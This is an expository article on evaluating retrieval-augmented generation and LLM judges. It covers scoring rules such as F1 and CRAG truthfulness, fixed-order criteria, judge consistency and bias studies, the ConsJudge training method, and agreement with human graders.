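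Flawed references also appear in popular benchmarks, including the one that Kamalloo and colleagues checked by hand. An evaluator can look for them by having a strong model answer every question without seeing the reference, then having a person read the questions where the model's answer conflicts with the reference. This would probably have caught the anthrax question, since a model with any knowledge of microbiology is unlikely to answer with the name of the bacterium.

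### Combining the scores into one number

Suppose the reference is sound and the evaluator wants a single score. F1 ranks the 90-day reply, which gives the wrong deadline, well above the short reply, which has no errors (0.75 versus 0.40).

This happens because F1 penalizes one wrong fact less than three missing ones. A reply that gives *k* of the four facts and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of *k*/4, so its F1 is 2*k* / (*k* + 4). Its score is 0.40 for one fact, 0.67 for two, 0.86 for three and 1 for all four. The 90-day reply therefore scores higher than a correct reply with two facts but lower than a correct reply with three. F1 still penalizes a wrong deadline more than a missing one, since an otherwise correct reply scores 0.75 if it gets the customer's deadline wrong and 0.86 if it leaves the deadline out.

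An evaluator who cares more about errors can give precision more weight. If *w* is the weight on precision, the weighted score is:

- Score = 1 / (*w* / precision + (1 − *w*) / recall)

F1 sets *w* to 1/2. The short reply scores higher than the 90-day reply only when *w* is above 8/9, which weights precision more than eight times as heavily as recall. At 8/9, a reply with only two of the four facts would score 0.90, while the gift-card reply, with all four facts and one invented rule, would score 0.82. An evaluator who wants the score to reflect omissions would find this weight hard to defend.

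Developers who train RAG generators often use a weighted sum instead. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes the usual reward as a sum of two parts, one for citing the required documents and one for giving the correct answer. With equal weights, a reply that cites the returns policy but gives the wrong deadline earns the same reward as a correct reply with no citation. In any such sum, a high score on one part can at least partly make up for a failure on another.

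With a single 1–5 rubric, the judge decides how to weigh the criteria, and the score, like any overall score, may not show whether a reply was wrong or incomplete. If 1 means wrong or no answer, "I don't know" gets the same score as a reply with every fact wrong. The evaluator can write more specific rules, for example that a reply with a wrong deadline can't score above 2. In *AgentJudgeBench*, structured rubrics improved judges' alignment by up to 6.5 points, but the benefit varied with the judge and the model whose output it was grading.

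### How much should a wrong answer cost?

*CRAG* subtracts a point for an incorrect answer but not for a missing one. It calls a system's average score its "truthfulness". The 90-day reply would presumably score −1, which is lower than the score for "I don't know".

Under this rule, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If it is right with probability *p*, and we leave out merely acceptable answers, the average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 1/2. If an error loses *k* points instead of 1, the system should answer only when *p* is above *k* / (1 + *k*). For example, if an error loses three times what a correct answer gains, the threshold is 75%.

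In a 2024 test, this rule reversed the conclusion about whether retrieval helped. The table compares GPT-4 Turbo's results with and without up to five web pages per question. Here an automatic grader labeled both perfect and acceptable answers "accurate" and gave them 1 point each.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Accurate | Incorrect | Missing | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0% |
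| With web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7% |

With the web pages, the model answered many questions that it had previously declined. Accurate answers rose by 2.4 points and incorrect ones by 14.7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would keep retrieval, while one who looked at truthfulness would turn it off. Retrieval comes out ahead only if an error costs less than about a sixth of what a correct answer gains. (With more pages and access to structured databases, accuracy rose to 43.6%, but truthfulness was still only 13.4%.)

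Two systems can also behave very differently but have nearly the same average score. In human grading of commercial products for *CRAG*, ChatGPT Plus had a truthfulness score of 41.5% and Meta SG had 41.4%. ChatGPT Plus gave more perfect answers (59.8% to 52.5%) but also more incorrect ones (25.0% to 16.0%). It left 1.9% of questions unanswered, compared with 21.8% for Meta SG. If the penalty for an incorrect answer were 2 points instead of 1, Meta SG would lead by 25.4 to 16.5. If it were half a point, ChatGPT Plus would lead by 54.0 to 49.4. These products have changed a lot since then, but the same arithmetic applies to any two systems when one answers more freely than the other.

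The penalty for a wrong answer deserves some thought, because the right one probably differs between a shop and a hospital. Evaluators can publish the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions so that readers can apply their own penalty. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses a judge to sort responses into these three groups by comparing them with the reference.

### Ranking the criteria in a fixed order

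Another approach is to avoid exchange rates altogether and consider the criteria one at a time. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, propose an order for comparing two responses. They point out that separate scores leave it unclear which response is better when one is more relevant and the other is more faithful. Their judge works through four steps and stops at the first one that separates the responses:

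1. If one response declines to answer, the judge decides whether the passages contain enough information. If they do, the response that answers wins, and if they don't, the refusal wins.
2. If both responses answer the question, the more faithful one wins.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

The order checks replies against the retrieved passages, without a reference answer. The next table applies the order to the six replies, assuming that the passages contain the four facts about returns and don't mention gift cards. The order compares the replies with errors by the share of their claims that the passages support.

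| Reply | F1 | *CRAG* score | Place in the fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | Joint first, before conciseness |
| Jumbled reply | 1 | 1 | Joint first, before conciseness |
| Short reply | 0.40 | 0.5 or 1 | Third |
| Gift-card rule added | 0.89 | 0.5 or −1 | Fourth |
| 90 days instead of 30 | 0.75 | −1 | Fifth |
| "I don't know" | 0 by convention | 0 | Last |

Two of the replies could receive more than one score under *CRAG* because its labels leave room for judgement. The definition of a perfect answer doesn't mention omissions, so a grader could label the short reply either perfect or acceptable. A grader could also count the invented gift-card rule as either a minor error or wrong information.

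The fixed order and F1 rank the short reply and the 90-day reply differently. Under the fixed order, the short reply wins at the second step because the passages support everything in it, so completeness doesn't affect the result.

The fixed order and *CRAG* are both meant to discourage made-up answers, but they rank "I don't know" differently. The fixed order ranks it below the 90-day reply at the first step, because the passages did contain the answer. *CRAG* scores it a full point above that reply. Xu and colleagues may not have intended this result. Their tests compare refusals with good answers to answerable questions or with made-up answers to unanswerable ones, but never with wrong answers to answerable questions.

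The order does not include coherence. The paraphrase and the jumbled reply are equally faithful and complete, so the choice between them depends on conciseness. The jumbled reply has 20 words and the paraphrase has 25, so a judge that measured conciseness by length would choose the jumbled reply.

### Problems with a fixed order

When the criteria are applied in a fixed order, a better result on a later criterion can never make up for a worse result on an earlier one. The short reply beats the gift-card reply because the gift-card reply contains one unsupported sentence, even though it also gives the deadline, the cost and where the refund will go. Many customers would surely prefer the gift-card reply, particularly if the shop does refuse to take back gift cards.

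The obvious fix is to ignore small differences in faithfulness, but this can produce a loop. Suppose that a difference of up to 0.10 counts as a tie, and consider three replies:

- X has a faithfulness of 0.80 and a completeness of 1.
- Y has a faithfulness of 0.88 and a completeness of 0.75.
- Z has a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.50.

X beats Y and Y beats Z on completeness, which decides because each pair is only 0.08 apart on faithfulness. But Z beats X on faithfulness, because they are 0.16 apart, so none of the three is the best.

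Broad labels avoid the loop but produce many ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) adapts the order for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and labels each answer as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. Four models answered 100 questions, each with six different sets of passages, which gave 3,600 pairs of responses to compare. Only 1,220 of the pairs, about a third, had a winner under the rule.

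Ties are less of a problem for Franzone and colleagues, who needed clear examples for training and could discard the rest. But an evaluator choosing between two systems might find that most questions end in ties and don't help with the choice.

Franzone and colleagues also dropped conciseness, which they consider subjective in legal answers and less related to whether the evidence supports an answer. They added correctness, measured against a reference answer, because a response can follow its retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. Correctness comes after faithfulness and before completeness.

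Where correctness comes in the order matters when the passages are out of date. Suppose the retriever returns last year's returns policy, which has a 60-day limit. One reply repeats the 60 days, and another gives the current 30-day limit from memory. The 60-day reply wins on faithfulness, so the rule never reaches correctness. This should be rare in the legal data, where each answerable question comes with a passage that supports the reference. It would be more likely at a company with an old policy page on its website.

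### How well do judges follow the order?

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, to test whether judges can apply their order of criteria. It has 2,000 pairs of responses in eight sets of about 250, five on answering questions and three on summarising documents. Some pairs come from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote or altered a response so that it had a particular fault, such as leaving out part of the answer.

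Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and got credit only if it chose correctly both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The researchers tested 11 models trained as judges and 9 general-purpose models. OpenAI's o1 had the highest average, at 55.3%, followed by o3-mini at 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 at 51.9%. The best of the trained judges, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4%.

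The averages hide large differences between the criteria. The last column includes two tools that Xu and colleagues tested for comparison, Ragas and MiniCheck. MiniCheck is a small model that detects unsupported claims.

| What separates the two responses | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable question | 96.0% | 87.6% | 96.0% (o1) |
| Refusal, unanswerable question | 48.4% | 32.4% | 60.0% (Ragas) |
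| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4% | 60.8% | 84.4% (o1) |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 54.8% | 70.4% (MiniCheck) |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4% | 40.8% | 48.4% (o1) |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 53.4% | 63.7% (o1) |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3% | 44.7% | 46.3% (OffsetBias-8B, a small judge) |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 36.1% | 36.1% (SFRJudge-70B) |

The scores for refusals suggest that judges favour responses that give an answer. That preference is right only when the question is answerable, so the 96.0% isn't very reassuring. o1 did worse than random guessing on conciseness. Xu and colleagues suggest that a bias towards longer responses contributes to this, and the wordier responses in that set were on average more than twice as long as the concise ones.

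Judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether the intended criterion had decided each verdict. When correct verdicts counted only if it had, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. The intended criterion usually decided verdicts on refusals and faithfulness, but often did not on completeness and conciseness. This check depends on GPT-4o reading the explanations correctly and on the explanations reflecting how the judges chose.

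Combining the verdicts of three judges rarely beat using the best judge alone, because the judges agreed about as often as they would by chance. Taking a majority vote over ten answers from the same judge also made little difference.

A more promising option is to give each step to a different tool. MiniCheck has only 7 billion parameters, yet it was 11 points better than o1 on the faithfulness of summaries and almost equal to it on questions. The order is a fixed rule, so ordinary code can apply it to the separate verdicts. In Franzone and colleagues' method, a judge labels each response on one dimension at a time, and the rule then picks the winner. When they repeated the labelling with other judges, 91.7% of the winners stayed the same and only 1.2% of the pairs reversed; the rest presumably became ties. All the judges were language models, though, so they could share mistakes about the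 law.

The benchmark measures how well judges follow one order, which may not be the order users would choose. The best scores come from models released by early 2025, and current models are far stronger, so the table is more useful as a record of which criteria were hard than as an estimate of how well today's best judges would do.

Franzone and colleagues ran 14 newer and older open models on the same benchmark and found them only slightly better than chance. Those results aren't comparable with o1's because the models had at most 27 billion parameters and chance was 50% instead of 25%. The researchers also used a different method. They counted the response to which each model assigned the higher probability as its choice, instead of asking for a verdict.

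That method reversed the length bias. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, and most of the models favoured the shorter response. They therefore did better on conciseness than on completeness and refusals.

Length also affected training. Ministral-8B chose the better legal response in 59.3% of pairs before training and in 66.0% after training on a mix of general and legal examples. When Franzone and colleagues added rewritten examples in which the better and worse responses were similar in length, accuracy rose to 84.9%.

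## Does a judge's verdict change with the criterion it is told to use?

A judge's verdict should change with the criterion. Suppose a judge must pick the worst of four replies to the returns question: the paraphrase, the 90-day reply, the short reply and the jumbled reply. It should pick the 90-day reply for hallucination, the short reply for completeness and the jumbled reply for coherence. But for any one criterion, its choice should stay the same if the evaluator reruns the prompt, changes the scale or translates the texts.

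Judges are often unreliable in these ways. To fix this, Liu and colleagues built ConsJudge, a method based on the four criteria that trains a judge on its own most typical judgments. This training seems to help somewhat, but it may also teach the judge to ignore the criterion in the prompt.

### Running the same prompt again

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models as judges three times each, with the same prompt and settings every time. It measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good agreement.

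| Judge | Is a summary factually consistent with its source? | Which of two chatbot conversations is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs.

Repeatability also depended on the criterion. In another test, the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each. The DeepSeek and Qwen models repeated their coherence and consistency scores well, but all three judges had poor repeatability on fluency. The repeatability measure, alpha, may partly explain this. If nearly every summary is fluent and gets a similar score, chance agreement is very high, so a few differences between runs can lower alpha sharply.

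Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote raised Qwen3's accuracy on the factual consistency test from 79.4% to 80.6%. With random sampling turned off, so that the judge always gives the same verdict, accuracy was 79.2%. Across the three judges, turning off sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts accuracy.

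Repeatability was much less of a problem in a study of essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. On the Portuguese essays, nine of the judges were dependable enough by the study's standard with a single score, and the other three needed the average of two scores.

The scores were repeatable but not accurate. The judges' average scores for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. A team that upgraded its judge between two tests of a RAG system could easily mistake such a drop for a decline in the system.

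### Changing the scale or the instructions

In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2025) examined how consistent judges are when the rating scale and the detail of the criterion's definition vary. They tested GPT-3.5 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 examples for each. The prompt defined the criterion in a full paragraph, in a short phrase or not at all. The judge answered on one of four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five phrases from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or yes/no.

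Longer definitions generally made a judge's five repeated scores more alike. Scores from 1 to 5 matched scores from 1 to 10 better than the verbal scale, and yes-or-no verdicts matched the 10-point scores poorly. A Mistral model was the most consistent of the five judges, although GPT-3.5 scored highest on a general benchmark.

Lee and colleagues also found that averaging five scores usually raised a judge's correlation with GPT-4. On harmlessness, for example, Llama's correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52. A higher correlation is evidence of greater accuracy only if GPT-4's scores were accurate.

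*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that detailed instructions helped. They made scores more stable across differently worded prompts, but no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

More recent judges are very accurate when they have a reference answer, but their errors still depend on the set-up. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to label one response to each of 600 hard questions as correct or incorrect, given the correct answer. They tested each model with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 set-ups.

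Judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely changed much, but the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong response did change. Detailed prompts lowered this share by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Reasoning effort made no difference.

These shifts are small in absolute terms. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so a 29-point shift among those errors involves only about six responses. The same shift would matter more if the judge were less accurate or if two RAG systems were almost tied.

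The 96.5% may also be too high, because for 553 of the 600 responses Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted as correct the verdict that at least 90% of the set-ups had given. All 60 set-ups agreed on 429 responses, so they were automatically scored as correct on those. On the remaining 171, their error rate was about 12%.

No single scale seems to be best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest match with human scores on a scale of 0 to 5. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, the ratings were slightly closer to human ratings on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3.

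Coherence scores may be especially sensitive to the rating scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests whether judges follow the meaning a rubric gives each number or rely on their prior associations with the numbers. On summaries, this reliance was strongest for coherence or relevance with six of the seven judges, and weakest for factual consistency.

### Changing the language

An answer judged correct in English should also be judged correct in Thai. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five judges and five datasets that together covered 25 languages. Each dataset had the same items in several languages. The judges graded only the datasets' own reference answers, so every verdict should have been "correct" and every grade 5 out of 5.

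Fu and Liu put the average Fleiss' kappa across languages at about 0.3. The individual results in their main table average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge overall. Aya, a model trained specifically for many languages, did no better than the general models.

However, kappa can make a judge look less consistent than it is. On a reading comprehension test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Because it rejected so few, its verdicts in any two languages would agree 95.5% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means they actually agreed about 96% of the time.

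Llama 3.3's kappa on translations, 0.15, was almost the same as GPT-3.5's, but it accepted only 53.6% of them. Its verdicts in two languages agreed about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An evaluator would be far better off with GPT-3.5's results.

### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression of a text makes the scores for separate criteria more alike. For example, a judge impressed by a well-organised reply might overrate its completeness. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports this tendency in language models and calls it "criteria entanglement bias".

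Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so similar scores alone don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation between scores for five writing skills after controlling for essay quality and judge severity. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect, lowering the median correlation for six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. People show halo effects too. On two sets of English essays that two trained people had also graded, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people.

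Putting several criteria in one prompt can also widen the gap between their scores. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a response about business ethics that got 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when a Qwen3 14B judge scored each criterion alone. When the same judge scored three criteria together, it gave the response 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality.

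The study calls this "rubric interference", meaning the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the prompt. On medical conversations, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict in both set-ups 88.7% of the time. But each conversation had up to ten criteria, and all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Reordering the criteria also changed verdicts.

Grading each criterion in a separate call is more stable than grading all four in one call, but it isn't always more accurate. Qwen3 32B agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, on 83.0% of verdicts with separate calls and 81.5% with one call. Qwen3 8B agreed more often with one call (77.3%) than with separate calls (72.9%). Separate calls also take four times as many requests, which may be worthwhile if the evaluator wants to report each score.

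If the evaluator wants only an overall verdict, the judge has to weigh the criteria itself, and its verdict may not reflect its own scores on them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' scores on individual criteria explained 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

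### How ConsJudge works

Liu and colleagues designed ConsJudge for judges whose verdicts change with the criteria in the prompt. It needs reference answers, but no human grades and no stronger model to imitate. For each training question, the method has five steps:

1. Four language models with 2.4 to 14 billion parameters each write three responses, and the method keeps one from each model at random. This gives four candidates.
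2. The judge receives the question, the reference and the four candidates under the eight prompts described earlier, four for single criteria and four for combinations.
3. Under each prompt, the judge writes out its reasoning and picks the best and worst candidates. This gives eight written judgments.
4. An embedding model turns each judgment into a vector, and the method calculates how similar each judgment is to all eight on average.
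5. The judgment with the highest average becomes the preferred example for training, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example.

If *r₁* to *rₖ* are the written judgments, the consistency score of judgment *i* is:

- *Sᵢ* = (1/*k*) Σⱼ cos(Emb(*rᵢ*), Emb(*rⱼ*)), where *j* runs from 1 to *k*

The sum includes each judgment's similarity to itself. That is always 1, so it raises every score equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

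The four replies from the start of this section can illustrate the calculation with three judgments instead of eight. The judge correctly picks the 90-day reply as the worst under the hallucination prompt, the short reply under the completeness prompt, and the jumbled reply under the coherence prompt. Suppose the similarities between the written judgments are 0.90 for hallucination and completeness, 0.70 for hallucination and coherence, and 0.60 for completeness and coherence.

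| Judgment | Calculation | Consistency score | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | (1 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 3 | 0.87 | Preferred |
| Completeness | (1 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.83 | None |
| Coherence | (1 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.77 | Rejected |

The method rejects the coherence judgment because it differs from the others, but it differs only because the judge was asked a different question. This seems to me the main weakness of the approach. It could happen often with coherence, which appears in three of the eight prompts, while each of the other criteria appears in four.

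### Training on the preferred judgment

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one. Let *x* be everything in the judge's input, *M* the judge in training and *M*₀ a frozen copy of the judge from before training. If *r⁺* is the preferred judgment and *r⁻* the rejected one, the standard loss for one pair is:

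- Loss = −log σ( β log[*M*(*r⁺*|*x*) / *M*₀(*r⁺*|*x*)] − β log[*M*(*r⁻*|*x*) / *M*₀(*r⁻*|*x*)] )

Here *M*(*r*|*x*) is the probability that the judge writes *r* when given *x*, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log(1/2), or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and the judge becomes twice as likely to write the preferred judgment and half as likely to write the rejected one. The value inside σ is then 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

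The effect on the judge depends on which prompt *x* contains, which is unclear because Liu and colleagues' notation lists only the question and the reference. If *x* contains the coherence prompt but the preferred judgment came from the hallucination prompt, the judge learns to give a verdict about hallucination when asked about coherence.

That partly fits their aim of having the judge learn which criteria suit a given set of responses. It makes sense for a judge that only has to pick the best response overall, but it would be a serious problem for an evaluator who wanted a separate coherence score.

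### Does ConsJudge improve RAG systems?

Liu and colleagues test the judge mainly by using it to train a RAG generator. For each question, the generator writes two responses with five retrieved documents and two without. The judge picks the best and worst of these responses using the prompt with all four criteria, and DPO trains the generator on that pair. They take better generator performance on six test sets as a sign that the judge chose well.

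The table gives the average score over the six tests. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also used untrained judges and judges they had trained to imitate GLM-4-plus, a stronger model.

| Generator | Judge model | Untrained | Imitating GLM-4-plus | ConsJudge | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2.4B | Llama 3 8B | 60.84 | 60.64 | 61.04 | 0.20 |
| MiniCPM 2.4B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.72 | 60.23 | 61.49 | 0.77 |
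| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 63.63 | 64.20 | 65.69 | 2.06 |

ConsJudge has the highest average in every row of the results table, but only the gain with the Llama generator is convincing. With that generator, scores rose on all six tests, by as much as 4.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. With MiniCPM and the Llama judge, scores rose on four tests and fell on two. The table has no margins of error, and a gain of 0.20 could easily be due to chance.

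ConsJudge beat the judges that imitated GLM-4-plus, even though GLM-4-plus graded two of the six tests. A judge can apparently learn something useful from its own judgments that it doesn't learn from copying a stronger model's.

The earlier test of how often a judge picks a correct response measures the effect of the consistency rule more directly. Liu and colleagues compared ConsJudge with a version that chose its preferred and rejected training judgments at random. The random version was 1.87 points less accurate for the Llama judge but only 0.32 points less accurate for the Qwen judge.

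Removing the reference answer from the prompt caused a much larger drop, about 11 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen. An evaluator with limited time would probably gain more from checking the references than from training the judge this way.

Liu and colleagues also checked how similar a judge's eight judgments were on each of 2,000 questions. ConsJudge's judgments were more alike than the untrained judge's, so its output changed less with the criterion. But its training selects for similar judgments, so the result doesn't show that the judgments were better.

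### The comparison with people

In a small human comparison in the February 2025 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues had people, GLM-4-plus, ConsJudge and the lexical metrics each pick the best response to each of 200 questions from the data for training RAG systems. ConsJudge agreed with the people about as often as GLM-4-plus did, and the lexical metrics agreed with them least often.

This is encouraging for a judge built on a small model, but the comparison leaves out the untrained Llama or Qwen model, which might have agreed with people just as often. It therefore doesn't show whether training brought the judge closer to people.

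The comparison also covers only the choice of the best response. Liu and colleagues don't report human agreement with the judge for each criterion. To measure that, they would need to have people choose under each single-criterion prompt and compare those choices with the judge's.

### Can agreement reward a shared mistake?

ConsJudge treats the judgment most like the others as probably the best. This works when the judge's mistakes vary from prompt to prompt, because an unusual judgment is then more likely to be wrong. If the judge makes the same mistake under most of the prompts, the method favors judgments with that mistake and may reject the only one without it.

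Repeated judgments seem to share most of their mistakes. If Qwen3's three runs in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test had made independent errors, a majority vote would have raised its accuracy from 79.4% to about 89%, but the vote reached only 80.6%. Judgments from eight different prompts probably vary more than those from three runs of one prompt, but they still come from the same model and rely on the same reference. If the reference is faulty, as in the anthrax case, all eight can be wrong.

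Even models from different companies make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasons, on 5,003 verdicts with human labels. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

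On all seven of their test sets with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels could produce this pattern too, so the judges were not necessarily wrong whenever they differed from the labels.

Training a judge to be consistent can reduce its agreement with a stronger judge. The rubric interference study trained judges to give the same verdicts when grading several criteria together as they gave when grading each one alone. For Qwen3 8B on medical conversations, the share of matching verdicts rose from 81.9% to 87.4%, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 when grading the criteria together fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, both figures rose.

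Consistency across languages has the same limitation. One variant of the method in *When Languages Disagree* (2026) raised a judge's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 56.2% to 58.5% but lowered its agreement across languages (kappa) from 0.55 to 0.50.

### Similar wording is not the same verdict

ConsJudge compares the text of the judgments rather than the choices they lead to. Two judgments could discuss the replies in nearly the same words and differ only in the final letter, "A" or "C". Embeddings often fail to reflect small changes that reverse a meaning, so the two could get a high similarity score even though they favor different replies.

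Conversely, a judge can make the same choice under two prompts but use few of the same words to explain it. It might choose the paraphrase under the hallucination prompt because the paraphrase contradicts nothing in the reference, and under the coherence prompt because it reads smoothly. Prompts that name the same criteria probably lead to similar wording, which would favour judgments from the combined prompts.

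A simpler rule would count votes. With four candidates, there are only 12 combinations of a best and a worst choice, so the method could prefer a judgment with the most common combination and reject one with a rare combination. Embeddings have the advantage of also reflecting the judge's reasoning, which matters because a judge can reach the right choice for a bad reason. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the embedding model, but they don't compare it with a vote.

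Neither rule tests whether the judge applies the criterion in the prompt. An evaluator can test this by changing one property of a reply at a time, much as Hu and colleagues did. Changing 30 days to 90 should affect the verdicts on hallucination and completeness but not coherence. Putting the sentences in a confusing order should affect the coherence verdict but not the other two.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, similarly propose that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the property being judged and change it when a small edit alters that property. They also warn against relying on agreement with existing labels. On five public datasets, simple models using only the surface form of the responses reproduced 55–67% of the labels, so a judge could match many of them without assessing the criterion.

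## How well do published frameworks agree with human graders?

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, so researchers also test grading methods against people. In such a test, called a meta-evaluation, people and the method grade the same responses, and researchers measure how closely the grades match. Published results range from almost no agreement to nearly as much as between two people. Much of that variation comes from how researchers measure agreement and what they ask people to grade.

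### Correlation, average difference and agreement rate

Suppose that a person and two judges each count how many of the four key points five replies to the returns question cover.

| | Person | Strict judge | Muddled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Reply B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reply C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply D | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reply E | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Correlation with the person | | 1 | −0.92 |
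| Same score as the person | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Correlation shows whether replies that the person scores higher also get higher scores from the judge. The strict judge always scores exactly one point too low, so its correlation is perfect. It would be fine for choosing the best reply but would understate how complete the replies are.

The average difference shows whether a judge is too harsh or too generous overall. The muddled judge has an average difference of zero, yet it ranks the replies almost in reverse.

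The agreement rate is the share of replies that get the same grade, or nearly the same, from the framework and the human grader. It is easy to understand but can be high by chance when one grade is very common. If 95 of 100 replies contain no hallucination, a judge that always answers "no hallucination" agrees with the human grader 95% of the time but misses all five replies that contain one.

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line, while Spearman and Kendall correlation use only the order of the scores. A metric that ranks responses well but puts most of its scores in a narrow range can have a higher Spearman correlation than Pearson correlation.

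### RAGCHECKER and its rivals on 280 pairs

Ru and colleagues tested RAGCHECKER in 2024 on 280 pairs of responses, using each of the 28 possible pairings of eight RAG systems once in each of ten subject areas. Two annotators compared the responses in each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality, on a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse".

For each metric, the researchers subtracted one response's score from the other's and rescaled the difference to the human ratings' range of −2 to 2. They then correlated these differences with the human ratings. The table gives some of the results, multiplied by 100 as in the paper, so a perfect correlation would be 100.

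| Metric | Correctness (Pearson) | Completeness (Pearson) | Completeness (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 38.89 | 32.13 | 21.85 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.75 | 47.88 | 45.67 |
| BERTScore | 30.34 | 37.93 | 40.05 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 8.22 | 4.90 | 1.19 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 41.07 | 53.16 | 61.35 |
| CRUD-RAG recall | 30.93 | 45.11 | 43.76 |
| RAGCHECKER | 49.66 | 60.67 | 58.11 |
| The other annotator | 63.67 | 71.91 | 68.36 |

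RAGCHECKER has the highest Pearson correlation with human graders of any metric on both criteria, but its lead on correctness is uncertain. With 280 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its correctness correlation runs from about 40 to 58, which includes the figure for Ragas answer similarity.

On completeness, Ragas answer similarity has a Spearman correlation three points higher than RAGCHECKER's. It only compares one embedding of the response with one of the reference, so it takes much less compute than RAGCHECKER. The gap could easily be chance, but it suggests that counting claims isn't clearly better than comparing embeddings for deciding which of two responses is more complete.

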